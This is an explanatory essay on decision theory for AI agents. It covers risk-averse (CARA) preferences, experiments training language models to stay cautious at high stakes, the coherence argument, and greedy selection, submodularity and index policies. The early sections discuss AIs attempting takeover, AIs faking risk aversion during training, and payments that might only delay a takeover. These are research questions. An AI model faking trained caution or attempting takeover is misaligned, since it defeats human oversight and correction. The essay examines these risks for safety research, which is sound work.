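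They recommend CARA over other kinds of risk aversion partly because of the separation derived above. An AI with CARA preferences doesn't take more risk as it saves its wages, so a trainer can reward the correct choice between two gambles without knowing how much the AI owns, what it expects to earn, or whether it counts the money of other copies as its own. CARA preferences should also remain stable when the agent reflects on them. An agent with another kind of risk aversion might reject a single gamble but accept a thousand repetitions of it, and so reason its way towards risk neutrality. Under CARA, the certainty equivalents of independent gambles add up, so an agent that dislikes one such gamble dislikes a thousand of them even more.

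But these preferences are extreme. With α = 0.01, a one-in-100-million chance of losing $2,000 outweighs a nearly certain gain of any size. Thornley and MacAskill warn that an AI with such preferences about human welfare might refuse very useful instructions or take drastic action to prevent a tiny risk of disaster, so they advise against combining CARA with the goal of maximising welfare. They want the AI to be risk-averse about its own resources, and suggest paying it in a way that makes it treat its users' money differently. Hedge funds do the same with traders, who are usually careful with their own money but get bonuses that reward taking risks with the fund's.

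One commenter on the LessWrong summary of *Risk-Averse AIs* argued that it might be better for early AIs to be willing to gamble, because a failed takeover attempt would be much more convincing evidence of danger than anything an AI revealed in exchange for payment. Thornley replied that AIs would attempt a takeover only if they had a real chance of success, perhaps above 1%, and that payments could also produce striking evidence. For example, anyone could give an AI some money, tell it to donate the money to a particular charity, promise not to punish it for disobeying, and see what it did. The commenter still thought a failed takeover would be more persuasive, but guessed that risk-averse AIs would be preferable overall.

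Alex Mallen objected that people can only buy work as good as they can measure, which is a serious limitation in safety research. Mallen also objected that payments might only delay a takeover until it was more likely to succeed. In response, Thornley proposes promising bonuses for work that people later judge to be good, and using the delay to build better-aligned successors. The bonuses might work, but only if the AI expects people to be in charge and able to judge its work when the payment is due.

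Mallen also worried that an AI with other aims would fake risk aversion during training. Thornley replied that risk aversion is simple enough for an AI to learn before it becomes capable of faking, and noted that researchers had made GPT-4o choose cautiously with only 32 training examples. That result shows that training can easily change a model's choices between small gambles, but it is little evidence about an AI that already has other aims and knows it is being trained. Even without faking, caution learned from small bets might disappear when the stakes are enormous, and researchers can test part of this.

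### Whether caution survives larger stakes

By default, the newest models are mostly not risk-averse. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between a sure number of tokens and an even chance of 20 tokens or none. GPT-4.1 valued the gamble at 7.57 tokens, GPT-5.1 at 9.29 and GPT-5.6 at 9.49, which they treat as fully risk-neutral. Claude Opus 5 was more cautious and more sensitive to context. Its valuation shifted by about 1.5 tokens depending on whether it saw the eleven versions of the choice together or separately, which made no difference to the three other leading models tested.

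A risk-neutral model can judge each gamble separately without ever choosing a dominated combination, so narrow bracketing does it little harm. But risk neutrality also makes an AI too expensive to pay off.

Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, trained small models on gambles with prizes of up to $100, then tested them on prizes up to 98 orders of magnitude larger. In each test question, a "Cooperate" option offered a good chance of a modest prize, and a riskier option offered a smaller chance of an enormous one. The target was constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) with α = 0.01. The table shows how often Qwen3-8B chose "Cooperate" at the largest stakes.

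| Method | How it works | Cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | The model imitates worked answers to low-stakes choices | about 70% |
| Tie training | The same, but some questions have options that are exactly equally good | about 70% |
| Direct preference optimisation | The model learns from pairs of better and worse answers | 52% |
| Activation steering | Researchers add a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity as it runs | 39% |

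Zhang and colleagues found similar effects in two other sizes of Qwen3 and in models from the Gemma and Llama families. The improvement is large, but even the best methods left the model choosing the risky option about 30% of the time. Zhang and colleagues agree that this is far too often for a safeguard against rebellion. The prizes were also imaginary, and the models might behave differently given a real opportunity.

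A model could also do well on such a test by learning a habit specific to the question format. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this by training models on a description of a character. They wrote lists of first-person statements, such as "I am risk-averse, not timid", along with the CARA formula. One copy of a model had the list in its instructions, and a second copy learned to respond as the first would, without seeing the list. The training situations were open-ended and excluded the test's format, a menu of two options with stated probabilities.

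Dhoot and colleagues used two Qwen and two Gemma models with 9 to 31 billion parameters. On the standard questions, the Gemma models learned to behave almost exactly like the copies that had the instructions, while the Qwen models improved much less. But when they changed the format, for example by replacing numerical probabilities with words or asking the model to divide up a budget, the best character-trained versions of the two Qwen models made the target choice 90% and 95% of the time on average, compared with 46% to 57% for versions trained on Zhang and colleagues' examples. These versions often staked the entire budget on the gamble when there was no menu. On Gemma, however, the older methods did as well or better in the new formats, so neither approach is clearly better.

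Other results suggest that the models had not learned the exact attitude to risk that makes separate decisions safe. The larger Gemma model was too cautious on every question that tested how risk-averse it was. All four models also became more likely to say that they preferred a smaller reward now to a larger one later, although the CARA formula does not involve time. Training a model to make one kind of local decision may therefore also change how it makes other kinds.

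### Must a competent agent maximise one utility function?

Dominated choices also matter to the coherence argument, an influential argument about advanced AI. According to this argument, an agent will sometimes choose a dominated sequence of actions unless it acts as if maximising the expected value of a single utility function. On this view, a very capable agent would avoid such sequences, so it would act like a utility maximiser. Many utility functions give an agent reasons to acquire resources and resist being shut down. If the argument is right, developers can't build a highly capable agent that lacks a single consistent goal.

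The theorem people usually have in mind dates from the 1940s, when John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences fit the expected value of some utility function if and only if they satisfy four conditions. The disputed condition is completeness, which requires the agent to prefer one of any two options or be exactly indifferent between them. An agent can also have no settled preference. Suppose it can't choose between a holiday and a bicycle. If it is indifferent, adding $50 to the holiday will make it prefer the holiday. If adding $50 to either option still leaves it with no preference, it has what philosophers call a preferential gap, and its preferences are incomplete.

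The philosopher Ruth Chang described a way for such an agent to lose money. The agent owns the holiday and the $50. Someone offers to swap them for the bicycle, and then offers to swap the bicycle for the holiday without the $50. The agent has no preference against either swap, so it might accept both and end up $50 poorer. This is called the single-sweetening money pump because only one of the two options comes with a bonus. The agent loses only if it ignores what it gave up in the first swap when it considers the second, which is a form of narrow bracketing.

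Thornley, who also co-wrote the CARA proposal, argued in 2023 that there are no coherence theorems of the kind this argument needs. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't involve dominated choices. The complete class theorem does, but it assumes completeness. The money pump argument also has assumptions, and Thornley rejects one of them. The agent's preferences allow both swaps but don't require them, so it can adopt a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. After swapping the holiday with the $50 for the bicycle, it refuses to swap the bicycle for the holiday without the $50.

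This policy requires the agent to remember what it has turned down. Thornley also shows that the policy never forces the agent to act against its preferences, provided that they are transitive and the agent can foresee both its later options and its own later choices. Without that foresight, the agent can be left with only outcomes that are worse than one it gave up. This happens if someone steals the bicycle and then offers the agent the holiday without the $50. Thornley attributes such losses to ignorance rather than a fault in the agent's preferences, and surprises can also harm an agent with complete preferences.

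John Wentworth and David Lorell replied that an agent with incomplete preferences would have a reason to make them complete. They treat the agent as a committee whose members each have a utility function and can each veto any change. Suppose that tomorrow the committee will receive one of two equally likely offers. One gives the first member a gain of 3 and the second a loss of 1, and the other does the reverse. If the members keep their vetoes, one of them will veto whichever offer arrives, and neither will gain anything. If they sign a contract today to accept either offer, each has an expected gain of 1. The committee then behaves like a single agent that maximises the sum of its members' utilities.

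The argument assumes that the committee can estimate how likely future offers are and that its members can bind themselves, since a member who loses tomorrow would prefer to back out. It also assumes that members can share the gains. If every offer hurt the second member and nobody could compensate it, that member would never sign, and the gap in the committee's preferences would remain. The argument therefore gives a reason to expect some gaps to close in agents that can alter or commit themselves, but it doesn't show that all gaps must close.

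Sami Petersen developed a formal rule for agents that keep their gaps. In outline, the agent compares complete plans at the start, rules out any plan to which it prefers another, and then acts only in ways consistent with a remaining plan. In the holiday example, the agent rules out making both swaps because that leads to the holiday alone, and it prefers the holiday with $50, which it gets by making neither. Petersen proved that an agent that follows the rule avoids dominated sequences, and argued that the rule does not in general make the agent behave as if its preferences were complete. The basic version assumes that the agent knows every choice it may face and remembers which plans are still open.

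These replies defend agents without a single utility function, but not agents that decide each step in isolation. An agent with preferential gaps avoids the money pump by taking account of its earlier choices or by planning ahead. But a CARA agent facing independent gambles can ignore its previous gambles and all the others on offer, and still maximise the expected utility of its total wealth. Evidence that an AI judges its tasks one at a time therefore does not show that it lacks a consistent overall goal.

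## Picking items one by one when returns diminish

An agent with constant absolute risk aversion can judge independent gambles separately because accepting one never rules out another. More often, an agent must choose a limited number of items from a list, such as jobs for the week, sites for sensors, or documents to read before answering a question. A greedy rule starts with nothing and keeps adding whichever item raises the total value most. How far it can fall short of the best set depends on which combinations the agent may choose and on whether the items duplicate or complement each other.

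### Limits that cost a greedy agent nothing

Suppose a worker has four jobs that each take a full day, and pays a penalty for every job that misses its deadline.

| Job | Deadline | Penalty if late |
|---|---|---|
| Report | Day 2 | 60 |
| Invoice | Day 1 | 50 |
| Repair | Day 2 | 40 |
| Order | Day 3 | 20 |

Erickson (2013), in the lecture notes *Matroids*, describes a greedy method for such problems. The worker considers the jobs from the highest penalty to the lowest, and commits to each one if she can finish it and all her earlier commitments on time. She can finish a set of jobs on time as long as, for every day t, at most t of them are due by the end of that day. She commits to the report and the invoice, rejects the repair because she can't finish three jobs by day 2, and commits to the order. She then does the invoice, the report and the order, and pays 40 for the late repair. No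 schedule costs less, because one of the three jobs due by day 2 has to be late and the repair has the lowest penalty of the three.

The method works because the sets of jobs she can finish on time form a matroid. This is a collection of allowed sets, including the empty set, with two properties. Any subset of an allowed set is also allowed. And if one allowed set has more items than another, the smaller set can gain some item from the larger one and still be allowed. The second property, called the exchange property, ensures that a greedy agent never gets stuck with fewer items than it could have had.

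Greedy choices are then optimal. If the greedy agent's items and those of a rival set are each listed from most to least valuable, the rival never has the more valuable item at any position. Suppose it did, and let i be the first such position. The rival's first i items outnumber the greedy agent's first i − 1, so by the exchange property one of them could have joined those i − 1. That item is worth more than the one the greedy agent took at position i, so the agent would have considered it earlier and accepted it. This is a contradiction, so no rival set can have a higher total.

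Richard Rado published this result in 1957. David Gale and Jack Edmonds later proved the converse, as the textbook chapter *The greedy algorithm and the independent set polytope* explains. If every part of an allowed set is also allowed but the exchange property fails, some assignment of values will make the greedy rule pick the wrong set. The workshop with two repair jobs is an example, because choosing the thorough method for one job rules out doing the other job.

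*Matroids and the Greedy Algorithm* (Edmonds, 1971) also considers choices that must satisfy several matroid limits at once. For two limits, Edmonds had a more complicated algorithm that finds the optimum almost as efficiently as the greedy rule does for one. A similar method for three limits would solve the travelling salesman problem, a famously hard planning problem.

The worker chooses jobs greedily but doesn't schedule them until she has finished choosing. If she instead did the job with the highest penalty each day, she would write the report on day 1, miss the invoice deadline, and incur a penalty of 50. An agent that must act on each choice immediately can get a worse result in this way even when the allowed sets form a matroid.

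### Diminishing returns and the 63% guarantee

A late report costs 60 whatever else the worker does. Sensors are different, because two sensors close together cover much of the same ground. Let f(A) be the value of a set of items A. The function is submodular if, whenever A is part of a larger set B and the item e is in neither,

$$f(A \cup \{e\}) - f(A) \;\ge\; f(B \cup \{e\}) - f(B)$$

A function has diminishing returns if a new item adds at least as much to a smaller set as to any larger set that contains the smaller one. The function is also monotone if adding an item never lowers the total.

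Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher (1978), in *An analysis of approximations for maximizing submodular set functions—I*, studied an agent that may choose any k items. If the value function is monotone and submodular, and choosing nothing is worth zero, the greedy rule obtains at least 1 − (1 − 1/k)^k of the value of the best set of k items. This bound is 75% for two items, 70% for three and 65% for ten, and it falls towards 1 − 1/e, about 63%, as k grows.

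Let OPT be the value of the best set of k items. The proof tracks the shortfall R_t, which is OPT minus the value of the greedy set after t choices.

1. Suppose the agent added the whole best set to what it already had. Extra items never hurt, so the total would be at least OPT. The added items would therefore contribute at least R_t between them.
2. Returns diminish, so the gains from adding each of these items by itself sum to at least their joint contribution, and therefore to at least R_t.
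3. At least one of the k items must add R_t/k or more by itself. The greedy agent takes the item with the largest gain, so it gains at least that much.
4. Each choice therefore leaves a shortfall of at most (1 − 1/k) times the previous one. The shortfall starts at OPT, so after k choices it is at most (1 − 1/k)^k × OPT, which is less than OPT/e.

*SPICE* (2026), a method for selecting training data for language models, relies on the same argument.

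For two items, the guarantee can't be any higher. Suppose the agent may choose two of these sets and wants to cover as many different elements as possible:

- {a1, a2, a3, a4}
- {b1, b2, b3, b4}
- {a1, a2, b1, b2}

Each set covers four elements, so the first choice is a tie. If the agent takes the third set, either of the others will add only two more, and the agent ends with 6 of the 8 elements that the first two sets cover together, or 75%. If the third set also covered something worth a hundredth of an ordinary element, that would break the tie, and the greedy agent would always take the third set first and end with 6.01 out of 8.

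Steps 1 and 2 also let the agent check its own result. The optimum can't exceed the value of its current set plus the k largest gains still available. Here the agent has 6, and the set it left out would add 2, so it can tell that the optimum is at most 8 without searching for it. *Adaptive Submodularity* (Golovin and Krause, 2010) applied an extended version of this check to networks of 46 temperature sensors and 357 traffic sensors. These limits showed that the greedy rule came closer to the optimum than its worst-case guarantee.

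Efficient planners can't offer a much better guarantee than the greedy rule. In *A Threshold of ln n for Approximating Set Cover*, Feige (1998) showed that for coverage problems no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction of the optimum above 1 − 1/e unless P = NP, which would mean that efficient algorithms exist for a huge class of problems that seem to require exhaustive search. This limit applies to the hardest cases, and a planner may still do better on ordinary ones.

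In *Best Algorithms for Approximating the Maximum of a Submodular Set Function*, Nemhauser and Wolsey (1978) calculated how much a limited amount of joint planning improves the guarantee. Their planner tries every group of q items and completes each group greedily. The table applies their formula to choosing 10 items from 100.

| Items chosen jointly | Computation, relative to greedy | Guaranteed share of the optimum |
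|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 65.1% |
| 1 | about 100 | 68.8% |
| 2 | about 10,000 | 72.5% |
| 3 | about 1 million | 76.2% |
| 5 | about 10 billion | 83.6% |

They also proved that no algorithm that uses this much computation can guarantee more. So when returns diminish, planning several choices together can improve the worst case only by using much more computation.

The guarantee is better when the items overlap only a little. Michele Conforti and Gérard Cornuéjols measured overlap by the curvature, c, the largest share of its value that any item loses when the agent already has all the others. They showed that the greedy rule obtains at least (1 − e^(−c))/c of the optimum. If every item keeps at least 80% of its value, c is at most 0.2 and the guarantee is about 91%. If no items overlap, c is 0 and the greedy rule finds the optimum. In the coverage example, the third set adds nothing once the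 agent has the other two, so c is 1 and the guarantee stays at 63%.

### Learning between choices

An agent that finds out a sensor is broken can take this into account when placing the next one. Golovin and Krause extended the theory to such problems, in which every item has a hidden state and the agent knows how likely the possible states are. The agent picks an item, sees its state, and then picks another.

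Golovin and Krause set two conditions on an item's expected gain, given everything the agent has seen so far. The gain must never be negative, and it must never rise as the agent picks more items and sees their states. They call the second condition adaptive submodularity. When both hold, an agent that always picks the item with the highest expected gain obtains at least 1 − 1/e of the expected value of the best policy with the same number of picks, even though that policy may plan for every possible series of observations.

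Even if the agent's picks offer as little as half the largest expected gain available, it gets at least 39% of the optimum. If it always picks the item with the largest expected gain and makes twice as many picks as the optimal policy, it gets at least 86%.

An agent can benefit greatly from reacting to observations, and doing so doesn't require planning ahead. Suppose a fault lies somewhere along a line of 1,000 test points, and each test shows which side of that point the fault is on. An agent that always tests the middle of the remaining stretch finds the fault in about ten tests. Golovin and Krause calculate that an agent that fixes the order of its tests in advance needs at least 125 on average. Testing the middle is greedy because the agent rules out as many possibilities as it can now, without considering later tests.

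The guarantee is much weaker when the agent has to identify one of many hypotheses with certainty using whatever questions are available. For 1,000 equally likely hypotheses, Golovin and Krause prove only that the greedy rule needs, on average, at most about 63 times as many questions as the best policy. They acknowledge that other analyses of the same rule give better bounds.

Golovin and Krause's conditions fail when seeing one item makes another more valuable. Suppose a prize worth 10 is in one of 100 boxes, a map shows which one, and the agent has two picks. Opening a box has an expected gain of 0.1, while reading the map gains nothing by itself. The greedy agent therefore opens two boxes and gets 0.2 on average, when it could have read the map, opened the right box and gotten 10. They use more elaborate treasure hunts to show that, under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can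 guarantee any fixed fraction of the optimum for such problems in general.

A different score can sometimes fix this. If the agent scored each pick by how much uncertainty it removes, it would read the map first. Golovin and Krause note that a substitute objective of this kind may satisfy their conditions when the original doesn't.

### When order matters

The value of a set doesn't depend on the order in which the agent chose its members. But if sensors move, the area they cover depends on the order in which the agent switches them on, as *Submodular Optimization Problems and Greedy Strategies* (2019) points out. Zhang, Chong and colleagues (2013), in *String Submodular Functions with Curvature Constraints*, give three conditions under which the greedy rule still works for sequences of actions:

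- Adding an action to the end of a sequence never lowers the total.
- An action adds at least as much after a short sequence as after a longer one that starts in the same way.
- Putting other actions in front of a sequence never makes the whole worth less than the original sequence.

If all three hold, the greedy rule obtains at least 1 − (1 − 1/K)^K of the value of the best sequence of K actions, the same guarantee as for sets. If the agent may use only certain sequences, and these have a matroid-like structure, the greedy rule obtains at least half.

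The third condition replaces step 1 of the earlier proof. In that proof, the agent could add the best set to whatever it had already chosen and end with at least OPT. Here, it must be able to follow the best plan after making its own greedy choices and still end with at least OPT. Those choices may reduce the value the plan adds, but by no more than the value they added themselves. Zhang, Chong and colleagues also give guarantees for larger reductions. If the reduction can be up to twice the value of the greedy choices, the guarantee for long sequences falls to about 43%, and if it can be up to five times that value, to about 20%.

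Almost any control problem consists of choosing a sequence of actions, but many violate these conditions. For example, the can-collecting robot violates all three when its battery is low. Searching in that state lowers the expected total by 0.5, but the same search adds 2 if the robot recharges first, so its value rises when it comes later. Adding a search before the plan "recharge, then search" lowers the expected total from 2 to 1.5.

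### Actions that change what the agent can do next

Diminishing returns alone are not enough to make greedy choices work well for an agent that has to move around. A shopper can take any item on a list at any time, which is why the greedy choice in step 3 can be compared with every item in the best set. But a drone can fly only to neighbouring places, and each flight changes which places it can reach before its time runs out. It may fly towards the nearest interesting site and end up too far from a much better area to reach it in time.

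In *Submodular Reinforcement Learning*, Prajapat, Mutný and colleagues (2023) studied agents that move between states and receive a reward with diminishing returns for the set of states they visit. One of their examples is a drone that surveys gorilla nests in a wildlife sanctuary, where flying over the same area twice adds nothing. They proved that, under common assumptions in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction of the optimum for all such problems, even when every action has a predictable result. The restrictions on movement remove the 63% guarantee, since the reward itself still has diminishing returns.

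They also identified two cases where a guarantee is possible. In the first, the agent has an action for each state that nearly always takes it there, wherever it starts, so choosing a state is almost like choosing an item from a list. A suitable algorithm obtains 1 − 1/e of the optimum, and ordinary gradient-based training obtains at least half once it converges. In the second, the agent may have to move through other states to reach the one it wants, but the reward has a curvature c below 1, meaning that visiting other states never reduces a state's value by more than a fraction c. Their method, SubPO, obtains at least 1 − c of the optimum, or 80% when c is 0.2.

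Prajapat and colleagues describe SubPO as greedily maximising marginal gains, meaning what each new state adds to the states already visited. During training, however, SubPO gives each action credit for the gains on all later steps of the episode, so its successes don't show that an agent can ignore the future.

The experiments compared SubPO with standard reinforcement learning, which gave the agent the full reward for a state even if it had already covered the area. With standard training, the surveying agent hovered over one dense group of nests, a simulated race car stayed near the start, and a simulated four-legged robot learned to stand still. With SubPO, the surveying agent covered a wide area, the car drove around the track, and the robot explored.

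They also tested whether the agent needed to remember where it had been. In the nest survey, a version without memory did as well as one that remembered its whole path, and it learned faster. The version without memory did slightly worse when the task was to collect a set number of each kind of item. In a building with two rooms joined by a corridor, it explored mainly one side, while the version with memory learned to explore the other room too. *Scalable Submodular Policy Optimization via Pruned Submodularity Graph* (2025) reports higher rewards with a newer method, but describes the research on such problems as limited.

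### Items that are worth little apart

The standard failure of greedy selection involves complements, which are items worth more together than separately. Suppose two items are worth nothing apart and 10 together, while every other item is worth 1. A greedy agent allowed to choose two items will take two of the others and end with 2 instead of 10. It would still end with 2 however much the pair was worth, so the greedy rule has no positive approximation ratio on such problems. Step 2 of the proof fails here because the pair's separate gains sum to zero while its joint gain is 10.

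In 2011, Abhimanyu Das and David Kempe introduced the submodularity ratio, which measures how badly this step fails. The ratio, r, is the smallest possible value of the sum of the separate gains divided by the joint gain, across any items the agent might already have and any group it might add. Putting r into step 2 gives a guarantee of 1 − e^(−r), which is 63% if r is 1 and 39% if r is one half. For the pair of complements, r is 0, so there is no guarantee.

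Complements also weaken the guarantees for agents that move around. *Global Reinforcement Learning* (2024) covers rewards that mix diminishing returns with complementarity, and finds that strong complementarity greatly reduces the share of the optimum that its method is guaranteed to reach. Prices can also fail when items are complements, because an item's value alone may give no indication of its value in a combination.

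An agent can solve the example by comparing pairs of items as well as single ones. But this method would also fail if three items were worthless unless the agent had all of them. A list of 100 items contains 4,950 pairs, 161,700 groups of three and about 75 million groups of five, so the agent needs some other way to tell which items belong together.

The same weakness could make a greedy agent safer, because some harmful plans bring no gain until the last step. For example, if a system opens only with several passwords together, collecting them brings no gain until the agent has the last one.

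### Choosing context, tools and models for language-model agents

Before a language-model agent acts, it or its developers must choose which documents to put in its limited context, which tools to offer it, and which model should handle each part of the task. Documents often repeat each other, so diminishing returns are a natural assumption. *AdaGReS* (2025) selects passages greedily within a limit on their total length, using a score that penalises redundancy. The method's theoretical support depends on the score being approximately submodular for realistic collections of text. But two passages can be worth more together than separately, as when one names a suspect's employer and the other gives the employer's address.

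*AIM-CoT* (2025) tested whether returns diminish for a model that chooses parts of an image to examine while it reasons. The test compared how much information a region added to a small set of regions with how much it added to the same set plus one more region. The gains were generally smaller for the larger set. This supports greedy selection in typical cases, although a particular image could still contain regions that provide more information together than the sum of what they provide separately.

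When there are few options, developers can compare every combination. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) selects pieces of text for a prompt. When there are at most 15 pieces, it checks every subset (at most 32,768) and uses these small cases to test its approximate methods. Its six main benchmarks have between 68 and 164 pieces, and even 68 pieces have about 3 × 10^20 subsets, so it chooses greedily there. Because nobody has shown that its objective is submodular, it treats the greedy rule as a heuristic and calculates a separate limit on the possible loss for each problem instead of relying on the 63% guarantee.

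The greedy rule is exact in one stage of *Trajectory2Gym* (2026), which chooses practice tasks for agents that use tools. Each task follows exactly one path, and only a fixed number of tasks per path count towards the total. A task therefore adds either one or nothing, and choosing it never reduces what a task on another path can add. All tasks that add one are equally good choices, so picking any of them is optimal. The guarantee covers only this stage, since earlier stages have already chosen some tasks by other rules.

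Tools are more likely to interact. *Self-Evolving Agents via Likelihood-Guided Tool-Space Optimization* (2026) scores each tool by removing it from the full set and measuring the effect on the likelihood of recorded outputs, then keeps the highest-scoring tools. This gives the best selection if the tools don't affect each other's value. Otherwise, the possible loss depends on how strongly they interact. For example, if two search tools do the same job, removing either one has no effect, so both score zero and the agent may lose the ability to search. *Why Sample What You Can Enumerate?* (2026) avoids this problem for questions about genomics by training a model to score every subset of a small set of tools. This is practical for ten tools, which have 1,024 subsets, but hardly for fifty.

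An agent can also combine greedy selection with planning. At each step of a reasoning problem, *DynaAct* (2025) greedily selects a small, varied set of candidate actions using a submodular score. It then runs a tree search to explore where sequences of these actions lead. The greedy stage only limits which actions the search considers, so the set has to include a good first step, but the greedy stage doesn't have to identify it.

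*Neural Bandit Based Optimal LLM Selection for a Pipeline of Subtasks* (2025) gives figures that show how much performance is lost when models that work in sequence are chosen separately. In its medical example, one model diagnoses a patient, and another can summarise the case first. The table shows the accuracy of the two best diagnosis models out of seven candidates.

| Diagnosis model | Without a summary | With a summary |
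|---|---|---|
| Med-III, a specialised medical model | 42% | 38% |
| Llama-3.3B, a general model | 41% | 43% |

A developer who picks the best diagnosis model first, and then adds the summary only if it helps, will use Med-III without a summary and reach 42%, one point below the best combination. The loss is larger if the developer makes the two choices separately. Med-III is the best diagnosis model by itself, and a summary helps most candidates, but together they reach only 38%, five points below the best combination.

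## Ranking tasks by index and charging for shared resources

A greedy agent choosing items with diminishing returns has to rescore the remaining items after every choice, because each choice changes how much the others would add. In some problems, the agent can instead follow an index policy, giving each task a number that depends only on that task and always working on the task with the highest number. In a few important cases, this gives exactly the joint optimum, even though the agent never compares different task orders.

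### Searching for the best of several options

*Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) considers a searcher with several closed boxes. She pays a known fee to open a box and see its prize. She knows how likely each prize is, and the contents of one box give no information about another. She can stop whenever she likes, but keeps only the best prize she has found. The boxes might represent suppliers or competing designs for the same product.

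Suppose box A costs 1 to open and holds either 10 or 0 with equal chance, while box B costs 1 to open and holds 6. Opened alone, A yields 4 on average after the fee and B yields 5, so B looks like the better box to open first.

- If she opens A first, half the time she finds 10, stops, and is left with 9. Otherwise she opens B as well and is left with 4. Her average is 6.5.
- If she opens B first, it is still worth paying 1 for an even chance of improving from 6 to 10. She always pays both fees and ends with 8 or 4, an average of 6.

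Weitzman's rule finds the right order without comparing the two. The index of a box is the number z that satisfies

$$c = \mathbb{E}\left[\max(x - z,\, 0)\right]$$

where c is the fee and x is the prize. If the searcher already had a prize worth z, she would be indifferent between opening this box and stopping. For A, half of (10 − z) equals 1 when z is 8. For B, 6 − z equals 1 when z is 5. She should open the closed box with the highest index, and stop once she has a prize worth more than the index of every closed box. Weitzman proved that no other policy has a higher expected payoff.

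The low prizes in a box don't affect its index, because the reason to open a box early is the chance of ending the search. In Weitzman's example, a firm can develop one technology for 15 that will save either 55 or 100, or another for 20 that has a 20% chance of saving 240 and otherwise saves nothing. The firm should try the riskier technology first, even though the other is cheaper and better on average. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (Beyhaghi and Cai, 2023) analyzes a version without delays, in which the index is 140 for the riskier technology and 70 for the safer one. Starting with the riskier technology has an expected value of 78, compared with 75 for starting with the safer one.

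They also describe a short proof by Robert Kleinberg and colleagues, which caps every prize at its box's index, so that A holds 8 or 0 and B holds 5. The best capped prize is then 8 or 5, which averages 6.5, the same as the rule earns. No policy can do better, because the fee for a box equals the average amount by which its prize exceeds the cap. A searcher who pays the fee recovers it on average only if she keeps the prize whenever it is above the cap. Under Weitzman's rule she always does, because the search ends when a prize exceeds the highest remaining index.

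The choice of score matters a great deal. A searcher could instead use the greedy rule of opening whichever box offers the largest expected improvement on her best prize so far. Scully and Terenin (2025), in *The Gittins Index*, give an example in which this rule earns 11.3 and the optimum is 11.4, and note that the loss can be arbitrarily large in other cases.

Weitzman warned that his rule depends heavily on its assumptions. If the searcher could open only one box in the first example, she should choose B. The rule can also fail if she may take a box without opening it. The best order for two boxes can then depend on what she finds in a third, and computing the best policy is NP-hard. *Pandora Box Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection* (2022) explains that she can still get at least half the optimum by either following Weitzman's rule or taking the box with the highest average value without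 opening any, whichever policy is better.

Correlated prizes are harder to handle because opening one box changes what the searcher should expect from the others. Beyhaghi and Cai report that if the correlations can take any form, no efficient policy can guarantee a fixed fraction of even what the best predetermined order would earn. *Nested search* (2026), however, extends the index rule to options whose correlations follow a tree structure.

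### The Gittins index

Opening a box takes one step, but most tasks take several and may go well or badly along the way. In the 1970s, John Gittins found an index for such tasks. At each step, the agent works on one task, receives a reward that depends on the task's state, and sees the task move to a new state with known probabilities. The theorem requires four conditions:

- The tasks are independent, so progress on one reveals nothing about another and doesn't affect it.
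- The agent works on exactly one task at a time.
- A task stays exactly as it was while the agent works on something else.
- The agent maximises expected total reward, discounted by the same factor γ at each step. Scully and Terenin's version also covers problems without discounting that are certain to end, such as Weitzman's search.

To find a task's index, imagine that the agent has only this task and can abandon it at any time for a fixed payment. The index is the payment at which she is indifferent between carrying on and quitting. With discounting, this gives the same ranking as the highest average reward per step that she can get from the task if she chooses the best time τ to stop:

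$$G(s) = \max_{\tau} \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t<\tau} \gamma^t r_t\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t<\tau} \gamma^t\right]}$$

A policy is optimal if and only if it always works on a task with the highest index.

Suppose a report takes two steps and yields a reward of 0 on the first and 20 on the second, while routine work yields 4 on every step. At γ = 0.9, the report's index is 18/1.9, or about 9.5, and the index of routine work is 4. The agent should therefore write the report and then turn to routine work, for a discounted total of 50.4. A myopic agent would do routine work forever and get 40. An agent following the index rule takes the unrewarded first step because the report's index already includes the reward from the second.

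Richard Weber's 1992 proof explains why the index rule is optimal. In it, each task's owner charges the agent a fee per step, set so that the agent just breaks even if it stops at the best time. Whenever the task goes so badly that the agent would quit, the owner lowers the fee just enough to keep it working. The agent can't make a profit on average, so its expected reward can't exceed the fees it expects to pay. Each task's fee never rises, and because idle tasks don't change, the sequence of fees is the same whenever the agent does the work. The agent therefore pays the most, after discounting, by always working on the task with the highest fee. The index rule does this and also breaks even, so no policy can earn more on average.

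The saving in computation is enormous. Ten tasks with ten states each have ten billion joint states, but only 100 indices.

The theorem doesn't hold when there are switching costs. Suppose one task gives a reward of 10 and then 8, another gives 9 and then 7, and the agent discounts later rewards very slightly. The index rule alternates between the tasks, switching three times. If every switch subtracts 3 from the total, alternating earns about 25, while finishing the first task before starting the second earns about 31. Jeffrey Banks and Rangarajan Sundaram proved in 1994 that adjusting the index doesn't solve the problem in general, because the value of working on a task depends on which task the agent worked on last.

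Ranking tasks by index can also fail when tasks change while they are idle. Suppose an agent has two one-time jobs and can do one a day. The first has a reward of 10 on any day, and the second has a reward of 6 today but nothing from tomorrow. If the agent ranks jobs by current reward, it does the first job today and loses the 6. If it did the second job first, it would earn 6 today and 10 tomorrow.

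### When tasks change while they wait

In 1988, Peter Whittle proposed an index for "restless" problems, in which an agent can work on only some of its tasks at each step, but the others may change too. For example, a search engine can revisit only a fraction of the web's pages each day, but any page might be updated.

Whittle replaced the limit on how many tasks the agent can work on at each step with a limit on the average number over time. Paying the agent a fixed amount for each step that a task spends idle enforces this limit. The Whittle index of a task's state is the payment at which working on the task and leaving it idle are equally good for the agent. This definition makes sense only if raising the payment never turns a state where the agent should leave the task idle into one where the agent should work on it. This condition is called indexability, and some problems lack it. When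 idle tasks don't change, the Whittle index gives the same ranking as the Gittins index.

The Whittle indices of the two jobs above are 10 and 6, so the rule still gives the wrong choice. Under the rule, every step of the agent's time has the same value, but here her time is scarce today and plentiful once both jobs are over.

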